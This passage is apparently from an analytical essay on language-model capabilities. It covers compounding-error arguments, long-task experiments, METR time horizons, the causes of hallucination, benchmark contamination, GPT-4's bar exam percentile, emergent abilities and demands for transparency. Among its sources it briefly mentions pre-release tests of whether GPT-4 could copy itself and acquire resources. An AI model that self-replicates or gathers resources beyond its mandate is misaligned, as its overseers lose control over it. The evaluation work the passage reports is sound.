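Dropping the assumption that errors are permanent changes the result much more. Miranda proposes a model with two states, on track and off track. At each step, an answer that is on track goes wrong with probability e, and one that is off track recovers with probability r. In the long run, the two kinds of change must balance. If s is the probability of being on track, then

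s × e = (1 − s) × r, so s = r / (e + r)

With e = 0.01 and r = 0.2, the answer is on track about 95% of the time. The formula doesn't include length, so an answer of a million tokens is as likely to end on track as one of a thousand. The 95% is the chance of being right at a given point, though, not the chance that every token so far was right. That distinction matters little to a reader who only wants the final answer to a calculation, but it matters when a model is asked to delete a file, because acknowledging a wrong deletion doesn't undo it.

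LeCun's phrase about leaving the set of correct answers might mean making an error that no continuation could correct, or it might mean making any mistake at all. Uncorrectable errors must be rare in written working, because a model can nearly always write that the last step was wrong and go back. Mistakes in general are common but often reversible. The formula is alarming only if it assumes that uncorrectable errors are as common as mistakes in general.

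A better argument for pessimism doesn't need the formula. During pretraining a model predicts text that people wrote, but in use it continues its own text, which may contain mistakes no person would make. Researchers have known about this mismatch since at least 2015. In Bubeck's favourite demonstration, GPT-4 picked a wrong digit and then justified it, which suggests that r was close to zero for that task.

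But r can change. Reinforcement learning gives a model practice on its own output, so it can learn to notice a bad step and recover. An outside checker can also help. If each of the 17 million lines in Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis had carried a one-in-a-million risk of a permanent error, the whole proof would have had about a 1 in 24 million chance of being correct. The proof checker Lean rejected wrong steps, so they could be rewritten.

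Reinforcement learning and proof checkers don't match the major redesign LeCun called for, though he could argue that they do. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 that systems able to plan their answers would have a blueprint "extremely different" from that of autoregressive models. He wanted them to improve an abstract representation of the answer before turning it into words, and he called searching through many possible texts horribly inefficient. OpenAI's o1, released six months later, still wrote its reasoning one token at a time. LeCun may be right about the inefficiency, but the redesign he had in mind turned out not to be necessary.

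Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, tries to strengthen the pessimistic case with a theorem that a model's advantage in telling right conclusions from wrong ones shrinks exponentially as a single chain of reasoning gets longer. The proof assumes that every step removes at least a fixed fraction of whatever distinguishes a chain that is on track from one that isn't, and it excludes backtracking and outside help. Liao calls the assumption about loss at each step an idealization and does not derive it. It is doubtful for language models, because a model can reread the original question, unchanged, at any point. Liao's advice to break long tasks into shorter pieces is sensible even without the theorem.

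### Experiments on long tasks

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from assumptions like LeCun's and reaches a more hopeful conclusion. If p is the probability of getting a step right, a model has a 50% chance of completing a task of ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. At 99% accuracy per step this is 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times longer, so a model can seem to have stopped improving on short questions while it gets much better at long tasks.

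They then tested models on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Most of the models got the first step right nearly every time. But when it answered without writing out any reasoning, Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main experiment, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

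Part of the trouble was that models did worse after seeing their own mistakes. The researchers rewrote the earlier answers in the conversation so that a chosen share of them were wrong. The more wrong answers there were, the less often the model got turn 100 right, and using a bigger model did not protect against this. With a completely correct history, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100, so the length of the conversation was not their main problem.

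This supports part of LeCun's argument, since one error makes others more likely. But the effect did not appear in Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. They may have learned to aim for the right answer instead of continuing the pattern. The software also removed their reasoning from earlier turns, and they tended not to refer back to their earlier answers, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from training.

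In another test, Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list whose values the models could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two very large models, could not get beyond six words when answering directly. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. For GPT-5, LeCun's formula implies an error rate of about one step in 10,000. That rate doesn't show whether GPT-5 made few mistakes or made more and corrected them in its working. The task is artificial, and the researchers describe success on it as necessary but not sufficient for long tasks in the real world.

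In other experiments, accuracy fell faster than LeCun's formula predicts. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5, Grok 4 and three other models on repetitive tasks without access to tools. One task was to move every letter in a string one place along a short alphabet, so that ADBAA became BACBB. The others were adding long numbers and multiplying strings of symbols used in quantum mechanics.

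If errors were independent, accuracy would fall by the same proportion with each additional letter or digit. Instead it stayed high for short strings and then collapsed, at a length that ranged from 7 to 344 depending on the model and task. The researchers rejected the exponential law on all 19 of the curves they measured. One formula that fits better is

P(correct) = exp(−β₀ N α^(N−1))

where N is the length of the string, β₀ is a basic error rate and α is how much that rate is multiplied for each extra letter or digit. LeCun's law is the case α = 1. Even an α of 1.01 makes the error rate about 20 times higher at a length of 300.

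So LeCun's formula predicted higher accuracy than models achieved on these tasks. One mistake leading to another can explain only part of the collapse, because a string is already wrong after its first mistake. Perhaps models lose track of their position more often in longer strings. Hou and colleagues leave the cause open, though, and several other curves fit their data about as well. A model would normally do these tasks by writing a line or two of code.

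Given these results, the models in Apple's Tower of Hanoi test probably knew what to do but failed to carry out the long procedure, as Sinha and colleagues argue. That is a weakness, but it is different from being unable to reason.

### How long a task models can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their performance on more realistic work. It pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has AI systems attempt the same tasks and fits a curve relating each system's success rate to the human time. A model's time horizon is the human time at which its curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that this measures task difficulty, not how long a model works, since models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

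| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

The figures for the two Claude models come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but within two months she decided this was much too conservative. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain (95% confidence interval: 5.3 to 66 hours) because METR had few tasks long enough to test it properly.

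METR published a harder set of tasks on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at a working week and reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The doubling time was about seven months when METR introduced the measure in March 2025.

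LeCun's formula could still hold despite this growth if e is falling, but e would have to be tiny. If a model succeeds half the time on a task that takes 100,000 tokens, the formula implies only about one permanent error in every 144,000 tokens. Correcting mistakes along the way is a more natural explanation for much of the success. METR's example of a typical task lasting several hours is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems, and nobody expects to do that without mistakes.

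GPT-5's failures are also evidence against random errors at a constant rate. METR runs each task six times, and on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every one of these tasks had a 50% chance of success on each run, about 97% of them would have had mixed results. GPT-5 seems to have failed mostly because some tasks were too hard for it, not because of chance errors in individual tokens.

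Researchers have since checked how reliable these numbers are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. However, a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early progress after GPT-4 was probably less impressive than it looks on METR's chart, but this doesn't apply to the progress of 2026.

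The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and mostly answers that a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's new set included some tasks that need judgment, and that models did much worse on these. Models designed evaluations for METR staff, who considered none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, who had doubted GPT-4's exam scores in 2023, said he was not surprised. This is a serious limit, but LeCun's formula didn't predict it, because an answer can be short and still show bad judgment.

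### Why language models make things up

LeCun also used the formula to explain hallucination. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a model drifts away from reasonable answers as it writes, so the chance of nonsense increases with length. This may be true of some long answers, but it explains the most familiar cases poorly. A wrong birthday takes only two or three tokens. With e = 0.01, the formula gives a three-token answer a 97% chance of being right, yet models often get the birthdays of little-known people wrong.

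In the same interview he gave a better explanation. Developers can train a model on the questions most people ask, but there are far too many unusual questions to cover them all.

Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, and three co-authors made a more exact argument along these lines in 2025, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They compared writing a true statement with the apparently easier job of judging whether a statement is true. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and the other half are random falsehoods. A language model can take this test by accepting every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. If the test is hard, the model must be giving some false statements a high probability, and so it will sometimes write them. Their bound is roughly

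hallucination rate ≥ 2 × (error rate on the true-or-false test) − (number of valid answers ÷ number of false ones) − δ

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. It should be small after pretraining, because a model that is systematically too confident or too cautious could reduce its loss by adjusting its probabilities.

Suppose, for example, that a model has no information about the birthdays of 20% of the people in a test. It can only guess whether a statement about one of these birthdays is true, so it gets half of those statements wrong, or 10% of the whole test. Each person has one valid date and 364 false ones, so the middle term is tiny. The bound then implies that the model will hallucinate on about 20% of birthdays, as expected, since a random guess at an unknown date is almost always wrong.

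Lecture notes from MIT (2026) contrast birthdays with grammar. Grammar follows patterns, so a model can use sentences it has seen to judge new ones. Birthdays are arbitrary, so knowing a thousand of them doesn't help a model predict another. Kalai and his co-authors estimate how many such facts a model won't know from the share that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% wrong.

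The result fits OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and still hallucinated. But the theorem applies only to a model that has to produce an answer. A system that outputs "I don't know" when its confidence is low can avoid hallucinating about birthdays altogether, so the theorem doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. It also doesn't explain some kinds of false statement, such as a summary that contradicts the document in the prompt.

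### Rewarding guesses

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but it often doesn't. Kalai and his co-authors blame this on how developers grade models. Most popular tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 10% sure gains 0.1 points on average by guessing, so a developer who wants a high score should train it to guess every time.

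They propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than t confident. With t = 0.9, for example, the penalty is nine points. A model that is 80% sure would lose one point on average by answering, so it should decline.

OpenAI's 2024 SimpleQA test consists of short factual questions, each with one right answer, and OpenAI counts wrong answers separately from refusals to answer.

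| Model | Right | Declined to answer | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 38% | 1% | 61% | 61% |
| o1-preview (2024) | 43% | 9% | 48% | 53% |
| o4-mini (2025) | 24% | 1% | 75% | 76% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini (2025) | 22% | 52% | 26% | 54% |

o4-mini beats GPT-5-thinking-mini when only right answers count. If each wrong answer loses a point, o4-mini scores −51 and GPT-5-thinking-mini −4. The newer model hallucinated much less mainly because it declined to answer about half the questions, not because it knew more. When it did answer, it was still wrong more than half the time.

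These rates are far higher than a user would normally see, since the questions were chosen partly because GPT-4 models got them wrong. That also makes the test a little unfair to GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that on prompts more like ordinary ChatGPT use, with web search available, GPT-5 without extended reasoning had a 26% lower rate of false claims than GPT-4o. With reasoning, GPT-5's rate was 65% lower than o3's.

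Progress was uneven, though. On PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, OpenAI found that o1 hallucinated 16% of the time and its successor, o3, 33% of the time. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both correct and incorrect. Better reasoning evidently doesn't supply facts a model never learned, and it can lead the model to make more claims than its knowledge supports.

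Skeptics such as Marcus were right that hallucination would outlast GPT-4. The evidence gives less support to the idea that models hallucinate because they write one token at a time. Models hallucinate less when they look up facts or decline to answer, and they can do either while still writing one token at a time.

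## What exam scores can show

Narayanan and Kapoor had two objections to GPT-4's exam scores. The first was contamination, meaning that test questions or close copies of them may have been in its training data. The second was about construct validity, or whether exams written for people measure the same ability in a machine. New questions would solve the first problem but not the second, because a model could get full marks on a new bar exam and still be a bad lawyer.

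### Problems from before and after September 2021

GPT-4's training data mostly ended in September 2021, so outsiders could compare its results on problems from before and after that date. The programmer Horace He tested it on easy problems from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. It solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor reported in AI Snake Oil that GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September 2021 but none from after 12 September. When they gave it only a problem's title, it produced a link to the contest where the problem had appeared. It had no internet access, so it must have memorised the link.

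The recent problems might have been harder. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) addressed this by collecting Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023, along with puzzles from a similar site, and counting how often each one appeared in public code on GitHub. After allowing for difficulty, GPT-4 did better on problems that appeared more often, but only if they dated from before its training cutoff. If the pattern arose only because programmers tend to share the kinds of problem that GPT-4 solves more easily, it should have continued after the cutoff.

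This is strong evidence that GPT-4 had memorised some test problems, but it does not show that OpenAI's published Codeforces result was too high. OpenAI had used recent contests for that result, and GPT-4's rating was in the bottom 5%, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged. They thought the other exams were probably contaminated too, but had no clean way to sort those questions by date.

### OpenAI's search for copied questions

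To check for contamination, OpenAI removed the spaces and symbols from each exam question, picked three random 50-character strings from it and searched the pretraining data for them. If any of the three appeared, OpenAI counted the question as contaminated. It then calculated GPT-4's score without the contaminated questions and reported the lower of that score and the original.

Narayanan and Kapoor called this method "superficial and sloppy" because it would miss a copy with different names and numbers. That objection is good for short arithmetic problems but weaker for long reading passages, where changing a name or two would leave most stretches of 50 characters unchanged.

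Oddly, though, GPT-4 got 64% of the contaminated multiple-choice questions on the LSAT right and 84% of the others. If it had memorised the answers, it should have done better on the contaminated ones. OpenAI searched only for the questions' text, so GPT-4 may have trained on many of them without their answers. The contaminated questions may also have been harder. OpenAI concluded that contamination had very little effect on its results overall. Its figures support this for word-for-word copies, but not for reworded ones, which its search would usually miss.

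Reworded copies are probably common. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists blog posts, teaching materials and written-up solutions among the ways that test questions get into training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for text that sets the same task as a test question in different words. They found at least one such duplicate for 76% of the problems in a Codeforces test set and for every problem in MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises. When they ran OpenAI's 50-character check on the duplicates, it caught 6.5% of the Codeforces ones and 0.3% of the MBPP ones.

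Whether all of this should count as contamination is debatable. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the duplicate in Olmo's data does the same job with different code. Programming courses often cover this, and nobody would accuse a student of cheating for having taken one. Narayanan and Kapoor admitted that the question of how similar is too similar has no objective answer.

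Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether practice on duplicates of one test's questions improves a model's scores on other tests. They trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves, but the model did not improve on a separate test based on detective puzzles. This suggests that it had got better at MuSR and not at reasoning in general. But Olmo 3 was close to guessing on the detective puzzles, so they may have been too hard to reveal an improvement.

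### Fresh tests that match old ones

A more direct way to detect memorised answers is to write a new test that is as hard as the old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, the collection of school word problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write a set of 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from a language model. To check that the two sets matched, they showed other people four old problems and one new one. These people picked out the new problem 22% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. People with a time limit also solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones.

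Some models did much worse on the new problems than on the original GSM8K ones. Yi-6B-Chat, a small Chinese model, fell from 44% to 36%, and many models in the Phi and Mistral families also scored lower. GPT-4 scored 91% on the old problems and 92% on the new ones, so memorised answers contributed little or nothing to its GSM8K score.

However, OpenAI had deliberately included some of GSM8K's practice problems, which are separate from its test problems, in GPT-4's pretraining data, so GPT-4 had practised this type of problem. OpenAI disclosed this and advised readers to treat the GSM8K score as partly the result of training for that test. GSM1k cannot show how much the practice helped, because its problems are of the same type.

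No outsider can say how much contamination raised GPT-4's scores on the other exams, since OpenAI kept the training data secret. The GSM1k result and OpenAI's own figures suggest that copied answers did not add much. Familiarity with the type of question may have added more.

Contamination is still a problem for newer models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports that some base models can reproduce complete test questions and answers that were not in their prompts. The researchers looked at 20 benchmarks. When they gave no credit for the leaked questions, some models' scores fell substantially and their ranking changed. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) examined 47 released models and found that contamination raised their scores by similar amounts, with rare exceptions. The models that reproduced test questions may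 be among those exceptions.

If contamination raises every model's score equally, the scores are still useful for choosing between two models. They are less useful for comparing models with people, as OpenAI did, because contamination doesn't raise the people's scores.

### The bar exam

Contamination is a minor worry for the bar exam, GPT-4's best-known result. OpenAI's check found no copied questions. The multiple-choice questions were official ones that anyone could buy, which makes them less likely to have been free online, although Narayanan and Kapoor thought the exam was probably new. The bigger problem was the claim that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers.

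The Uniform Bar Exam is worth 400 points, half for multiple-choice questions and half for essays and other written tasks. GPT-4 scored 158 on the first half and 140 on the second, for a total of 298. The pass mark is 270 in most states that use the exam.

The organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for its figure. Eric Martínez, a legal scholar and cognitive scientist, looked for one in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*. The closest thing he found was a footnote mentioning an online percentile chart, in a draft paper by the researchers who had given GPT-4 the exam. The best-known charts are for the Illinois bar exam. In the chart for February 2019, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February failed it in July, so if OpenAI used this chart, GPT-4 was near the top 10% of a group made up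 mostly of people retaking the exam. On the July chart, its score was at about the 68th percentile.

Even in July, about 23% of test takers are repeating the exam, so Martínez also estimated how GPT-4 compared with people taking it for the first time. He took their average score, 287.6, from official data. He assumed scores follow a normal distribution and worked out the standard deviation from the pass mark and pass rate in New York. His results imply a standard deviation of about 34 points. GPT-4 scored 10.4 points, or 0.3 standard deviations, above the average, which puts it ahead of about 62% of first-time takers.

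| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, February | 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| Illinois, July | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 45th or 48th | 69th | 15th |

(Martínez gives both figures for the whole exam in the bottom row, in different parts of the paper.)

OpenAI's claim was about "test takers", so the fairest corrections are the July and first-time figures, which show that the claim was 20 to 30 percentile points too high. The bottom row instead compares GPT-4 only with people who qualified as lawyers. Any candidate's percentile would fall if the comparison left out everyone who failed.

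The essay marks are also doubtful. The graders were lawyers from the team that ran the test, and they had no training in marking bar exams. They compared GPT-4's essays with sample answers from successful candidates in Maryland, whose marks are unknown, and did not report using an official marking guide. Other lawyers later marked some of the essays without knowing who had written them and gave the same marks or higher, but they also lacked training and official guidance. Martínez calculates that if the marks were nine points too high, GPT-4's essays would fall from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time takers.

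But GPT-4 almost certainly did pass the exam. It would have failed only if the marks were more than 28 points too generous. When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice half, GPT-4 got 75.6% right, almost exactly the original result.

### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10% on the bar exam, so OpenAI's figures made GPT-4's improvement look enormous. Percentiles exaggerate changes in the middle of a distribution, where many people have similar scores. GPT-4's actual score was 40% higher than GPT-3.5's, which is a big improvement but sounds less dramatic than the change in percentile.

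Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made a similar argument about "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly and unpredictably as models get larger. They argued that the suddenness often comes from the researcher's choice of metric. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets a mark only if every digit is right. If the model has a probability p of getting each digit right, its chance of getting the mark is p⁵, by the same formula LeCun used for compounding errors. The table shows four imaginary models, from smallest to largest.

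| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong digits falls steadily, but a researcher who counts only fully correct answers would see almost no ability in the first two models and a great deal in the last. The smallest model would probably score zero on a test of 100 sums.

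Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the formula's assumption of independent errors isn't strictly true. They tested the idea on arithmetic with GPT-3 models of different sizes. When they measured how far each answer was from the right one, the improvement looked gradual instead of sudden. When they used many more sums, they found that even the smallest models got some exactly right. They also looked at claims of emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, and found that over 92% of them relied on two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a partly right answer.

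One reply is that a sum with four correct digits out of five is still wrong. People usually need the whole answer, so a model can become useful quite suddenly even if it improves gradually. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* asks whether such an ability should still count as emergent, which seems to be mostly a question about what "emergent" means.

Other researchers found sudden changes that remained under a better metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. On two large multiple-choice exams, performance improved sharply only once the loss fell below a certain level, even when measured by the probability the model gave to the right answer, which can rise gradually. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*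 (2025) also reports abrupt changes in continuous measures, though only for small models. So the choice of metric probably explains many claims of sudden abilities, but not all of them.

Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, a research institute, that bigger models do perform better, though the word "mirage" in the paper's title is easy to misread as a claim that the abilities themselves are illusory. His argument is evidence against sudden leaps, and it also suggests that small models that scored zero had some ability.

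It also fits OpenAI's successful forecast of GPT-4's results on programming problems. The forecast used the average logarithm of the pass rate, which changes gradually with computing power. OpenAI had to leave out the problems that smaller models never solved, because it had no trend to extend for them.

### What an exam measures in a machine

Bar examiners can't test everything a lawyer does, so they test a sample and assume that someone who answers well could also answer similar questions and use the same knowledge at work. In *How do we know how smart AI systems are?* (Science, 2023), Melanie Mitchell argued that this assumption is risky with machines. People cannot memorise vast amounts of text related to a test, she argued, and when they get a question right they can usually apply the same understanding elsewhere, but neither can be safely assumed of a language model.

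A professor at the Wharton business school had given ChatGPT an A+ for an answer to an exam question. When Mitchell asked ChatGPT about the same concept in different words, its answer was incoherent. But that version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, as the host pointed out in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 088*. A reader of AI Snake Oil reported that GPT-4 got Mitchell's version right every time. GPT-4 did fail badly on her variant of a physical reasoning test that Microsoft had used as evidence of general intelligence. These are single examples, so they are weak evidence of how often GPT-4 failed on variants of test questions.

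Her examples of shortcuts in older AI systems show more clearly how construct validity differs from contamination. One system learned to recognise cancerous skin tumours partly from the presence of a ruler in the photograph, because photographs of harmless tumours tended not to include one. Another did as well as people on a reasoning test because the right answers were more likely to contain certain words, such as "not". Neither system needed to memorise the test, and new questions written in the same way would have had the same flaw.

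GPT-4's results suggest that its abilities were not related to each other in the way a person's are. It scored 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, an American school mathematics contest, about what random guessing would give. On the AMC 12, a harder contest for older students, it scored 60. Each contest has only 25 questions, so luck may explain some of the difference. Luck is less likely to explain why GPT-4 did so well on the GRE's verbal section and so badly in AP English Literature.

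Narayanan and Kapoor added that professional exams put too much weight on subject knowledge, which is what language models are best at, and too little on practical skills. Martínez's results fit this well, since GPT-4 did best on the multiple-choice questions and worst on the essays, which are closer to a lawyer's work. He also pointed out that people take the bar exam without their books, while GPT-4 had in effect absorbed a library during training. Instead of testing models on exams, Narayanan and Kapoor proposed studying professionals who use AI tools in their work.

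This is a convincing reason not to infer from a bar exam score that GPT-4 could work as a lawyer. But it is not evidence that GPT-4 couldn't, because an invalid test doesn't show either ability or inability. Narayanan and Kapoor also called it "far-fetched" that ChatGPT could replace professionals, and for that claim they needed other evidence, such as the difficulty of automating whole jobs.

The exams were more useful for comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 than with people, because both models had similar advantages over people. GPT-4 did better on most of the exams and much better on tests unlike any professional exam, such as Kosinski's stricter set of stories about false beliefs. The higher marks therefore reflected a real improvement, but were a poor measure of how close GPT-4 had come to a human professional.

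## The demand for open evaluation

The doubts about GPT-4's exam scores would have been much easier to settle if outsiders had been able to search its training data. Marcus thought the secrecy was a more serious problem than any of GPT-4's mistakes, because it kept other scientists from checking OpenAI's and Microsoft's claims.

### What OpenAI kept secret

In its technical report, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 was a transformer and that its pretraining data included public material, such as web pages, and data licensed from other companies. Citing competition and safety, it gave no further details about the model's size or design, hardware, computing power, dataset construction, or training method. Sutskever told The Verge that week that competition mattered more at the time, though he expected that to change.

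OpenAI did offer some outside scrutiny. It said it was committed to independent auditing and planned to share more technical details with third parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. It also released Evals, its software for writing and running tests. Before GPT-4's release, the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether early versions could copy themselves and acquire resources. The testers could not train the model further, and they did not get the final version.

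Outsiders still depended on OpenAI to disclose problems with its data. While checking for contamination, OpenAI's staff found that they had accidentally mixed parts of BIG-Bench, a collection of tests, into the training data, so they left BIG-Bench out of their results. OpenAI deserves credit for admitting this in a footnote, but a researcher who tested GPT-4 on BIG-Bench without reading the footnote could easily have published a meaningless score.

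### Marcus's argument

Marcus's first response to GPT-4, which Communications of the ACM republished, called the release "a step backwards for science". Ten days later, in "The Sparks of AGI? Or the End of Science?", he turned this complaint into an argument against the Microsoft paper.

1. If GPT-4 has a general form of intelligence, it can solve problems unlike those in its training data.
2. To know whether a problem is unlike those in the training data, a tester has to know what the data contain.
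3. OpenAI kept the data secret.
4. So the scientific community could not test Microsoft's claim.

He compared OpenAI to a crank who demands scientific credit for an idea but will only show people its output. Coca-Cola can keep its formula secret, he wrote, but nobody gives the company scientific credit for it. If a new formula might give people fatal medical advice, he added, the public would want hearings. He concluded that people should demand transparency and, if the companies refused, consider shutting the projects down.

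The second premise is the weak one, because outsiders could learn a good deal about how far GPT-4's skills generalised without OpenAI's secret data. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 added badly in base 9, and they didn't need the data to know that base 10 is more common in any large body of text. McCoy and colleagues used a public sample of web text in place of the data.

But tests that use altered problems are better at exposing recall than at ruling it out, because a model that does well might have trained on the altered version too. Bubeck's unicorn test had this weakness, and he could not check the training data either. Marcus was therefore right that outsiders could not confirm Microsoft's claim, but he went too far when he wrote that it "literally cannot be tested with serious scrutiny".

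Access to the data would not have settled every dispute about contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues found reworded questions in Olmo 3's published data, but it was debatable which of them should count as contamination.

Marcus also passed on a worry from Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University and his frequent co-author. According to Davis, OpenAI had begun to add users' experiments to its training data. If someone invented a puzzle to test GPT-4, the next model might therefore be trained on it, and that model's success on the puzzle would then mean little.

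This worry was reasonable for ChatGPT but applied less to the API, which programmers use to send text to a model from their own software. OpenAI had announced on 1 March 2023 that it would no longer train on text sent through the API unless the customer agreed, and many of the systematic studies used the API. Researchers also exposed their questions by publishing them. ARC Prize keeps some puzzles hidden for this reason, though a company still receives the hidden puzzles when someone tests its commercial model on them.

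### Closed models as baselines

Researchers usually judge a new method by comparing it with a strong existing system, called a baseline. After March 2023, GPT-4 was the obvious choice. In April, the computational linguist Anna Rogers objected to using it this way and proposed a rule, which Willison quotes in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*: "That which is not open and reasonably reproducible cannot be considered a requisite baseline."

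The rule makes sense for comparisons. Suppose a student's new method scores 80% on a test and GPT-4 scores 85%. GPT-4 may have a better design, more data or more computing power, or it may have trained on the test, and the student can't find out which. A reviewer who rejects the method for scoring lower does so without knowing why GPT-4 scored higher.

Rogers went further and wrote that closed models "cannot be meaningfully studied". That claim is harder to accept, because researchers learned something about GPT-4 from the reversal curse and the cipher results even though the model was closed. But Berglund and colleagues needed a model they could train on invented facts to be sure what caused the reversal curse.

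### The statement on the pause letter

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Marcus signed it. The letter's first footnote cited the "stochastic parrots" paper. On 31 March the paper's four listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, a research institute that Gebru founded.

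They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks that identify synthetic media. But they wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined "powerful digital minds" overshadowed these proposals (quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). They counted alarm about AI as hype, along with advertising for it, because both exaggerate what the systems can do. They argued that such language encourages people to trust ChatGPT uncritically and to assign agency to the software when its builders are accountable (quoted in Axbom, 2023).

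The skeptics asked for laws to enforce transparency. In *AI Ethics and Actions Beyond the Hype*, Detlaf summarises the demand as requiring companies to document and disclose their training data and model architectures, and to be accountable for what their products produce. Marcus wanted disclosure partly so that scientists could test claims about intelligence. Gebru and her co-authors were more concerned that companies were exploiting workers and taking people's data, and that a few firms were gaining power. A list of data sources would help a novelist find out whether a company had used her books, even if it did not help anyone interpret GPT-4's bar exam score.

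The two sides agreed more than their tone suggests, since the pause letter also called for independent outside experts to audit safety procedures. One could also demand disclosure without believing that GPT-4's abilities were exaggerated. A more capable model gives the public more reason to want scrutiny, although it also strengthens the safety argument for secrecy.

### GPT-4 in March and June

Researchers need the same model to repeat an experiment, but OpenAI kept changing GPT-4. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the versions OpenAI offered through its API in March and June 2023. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4.

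| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84% | 51% |
| Writing code that runs exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same code with surrounding text removed | 52% | 70% |
| Share of opinion-survey questions answered | 98% | 22% |
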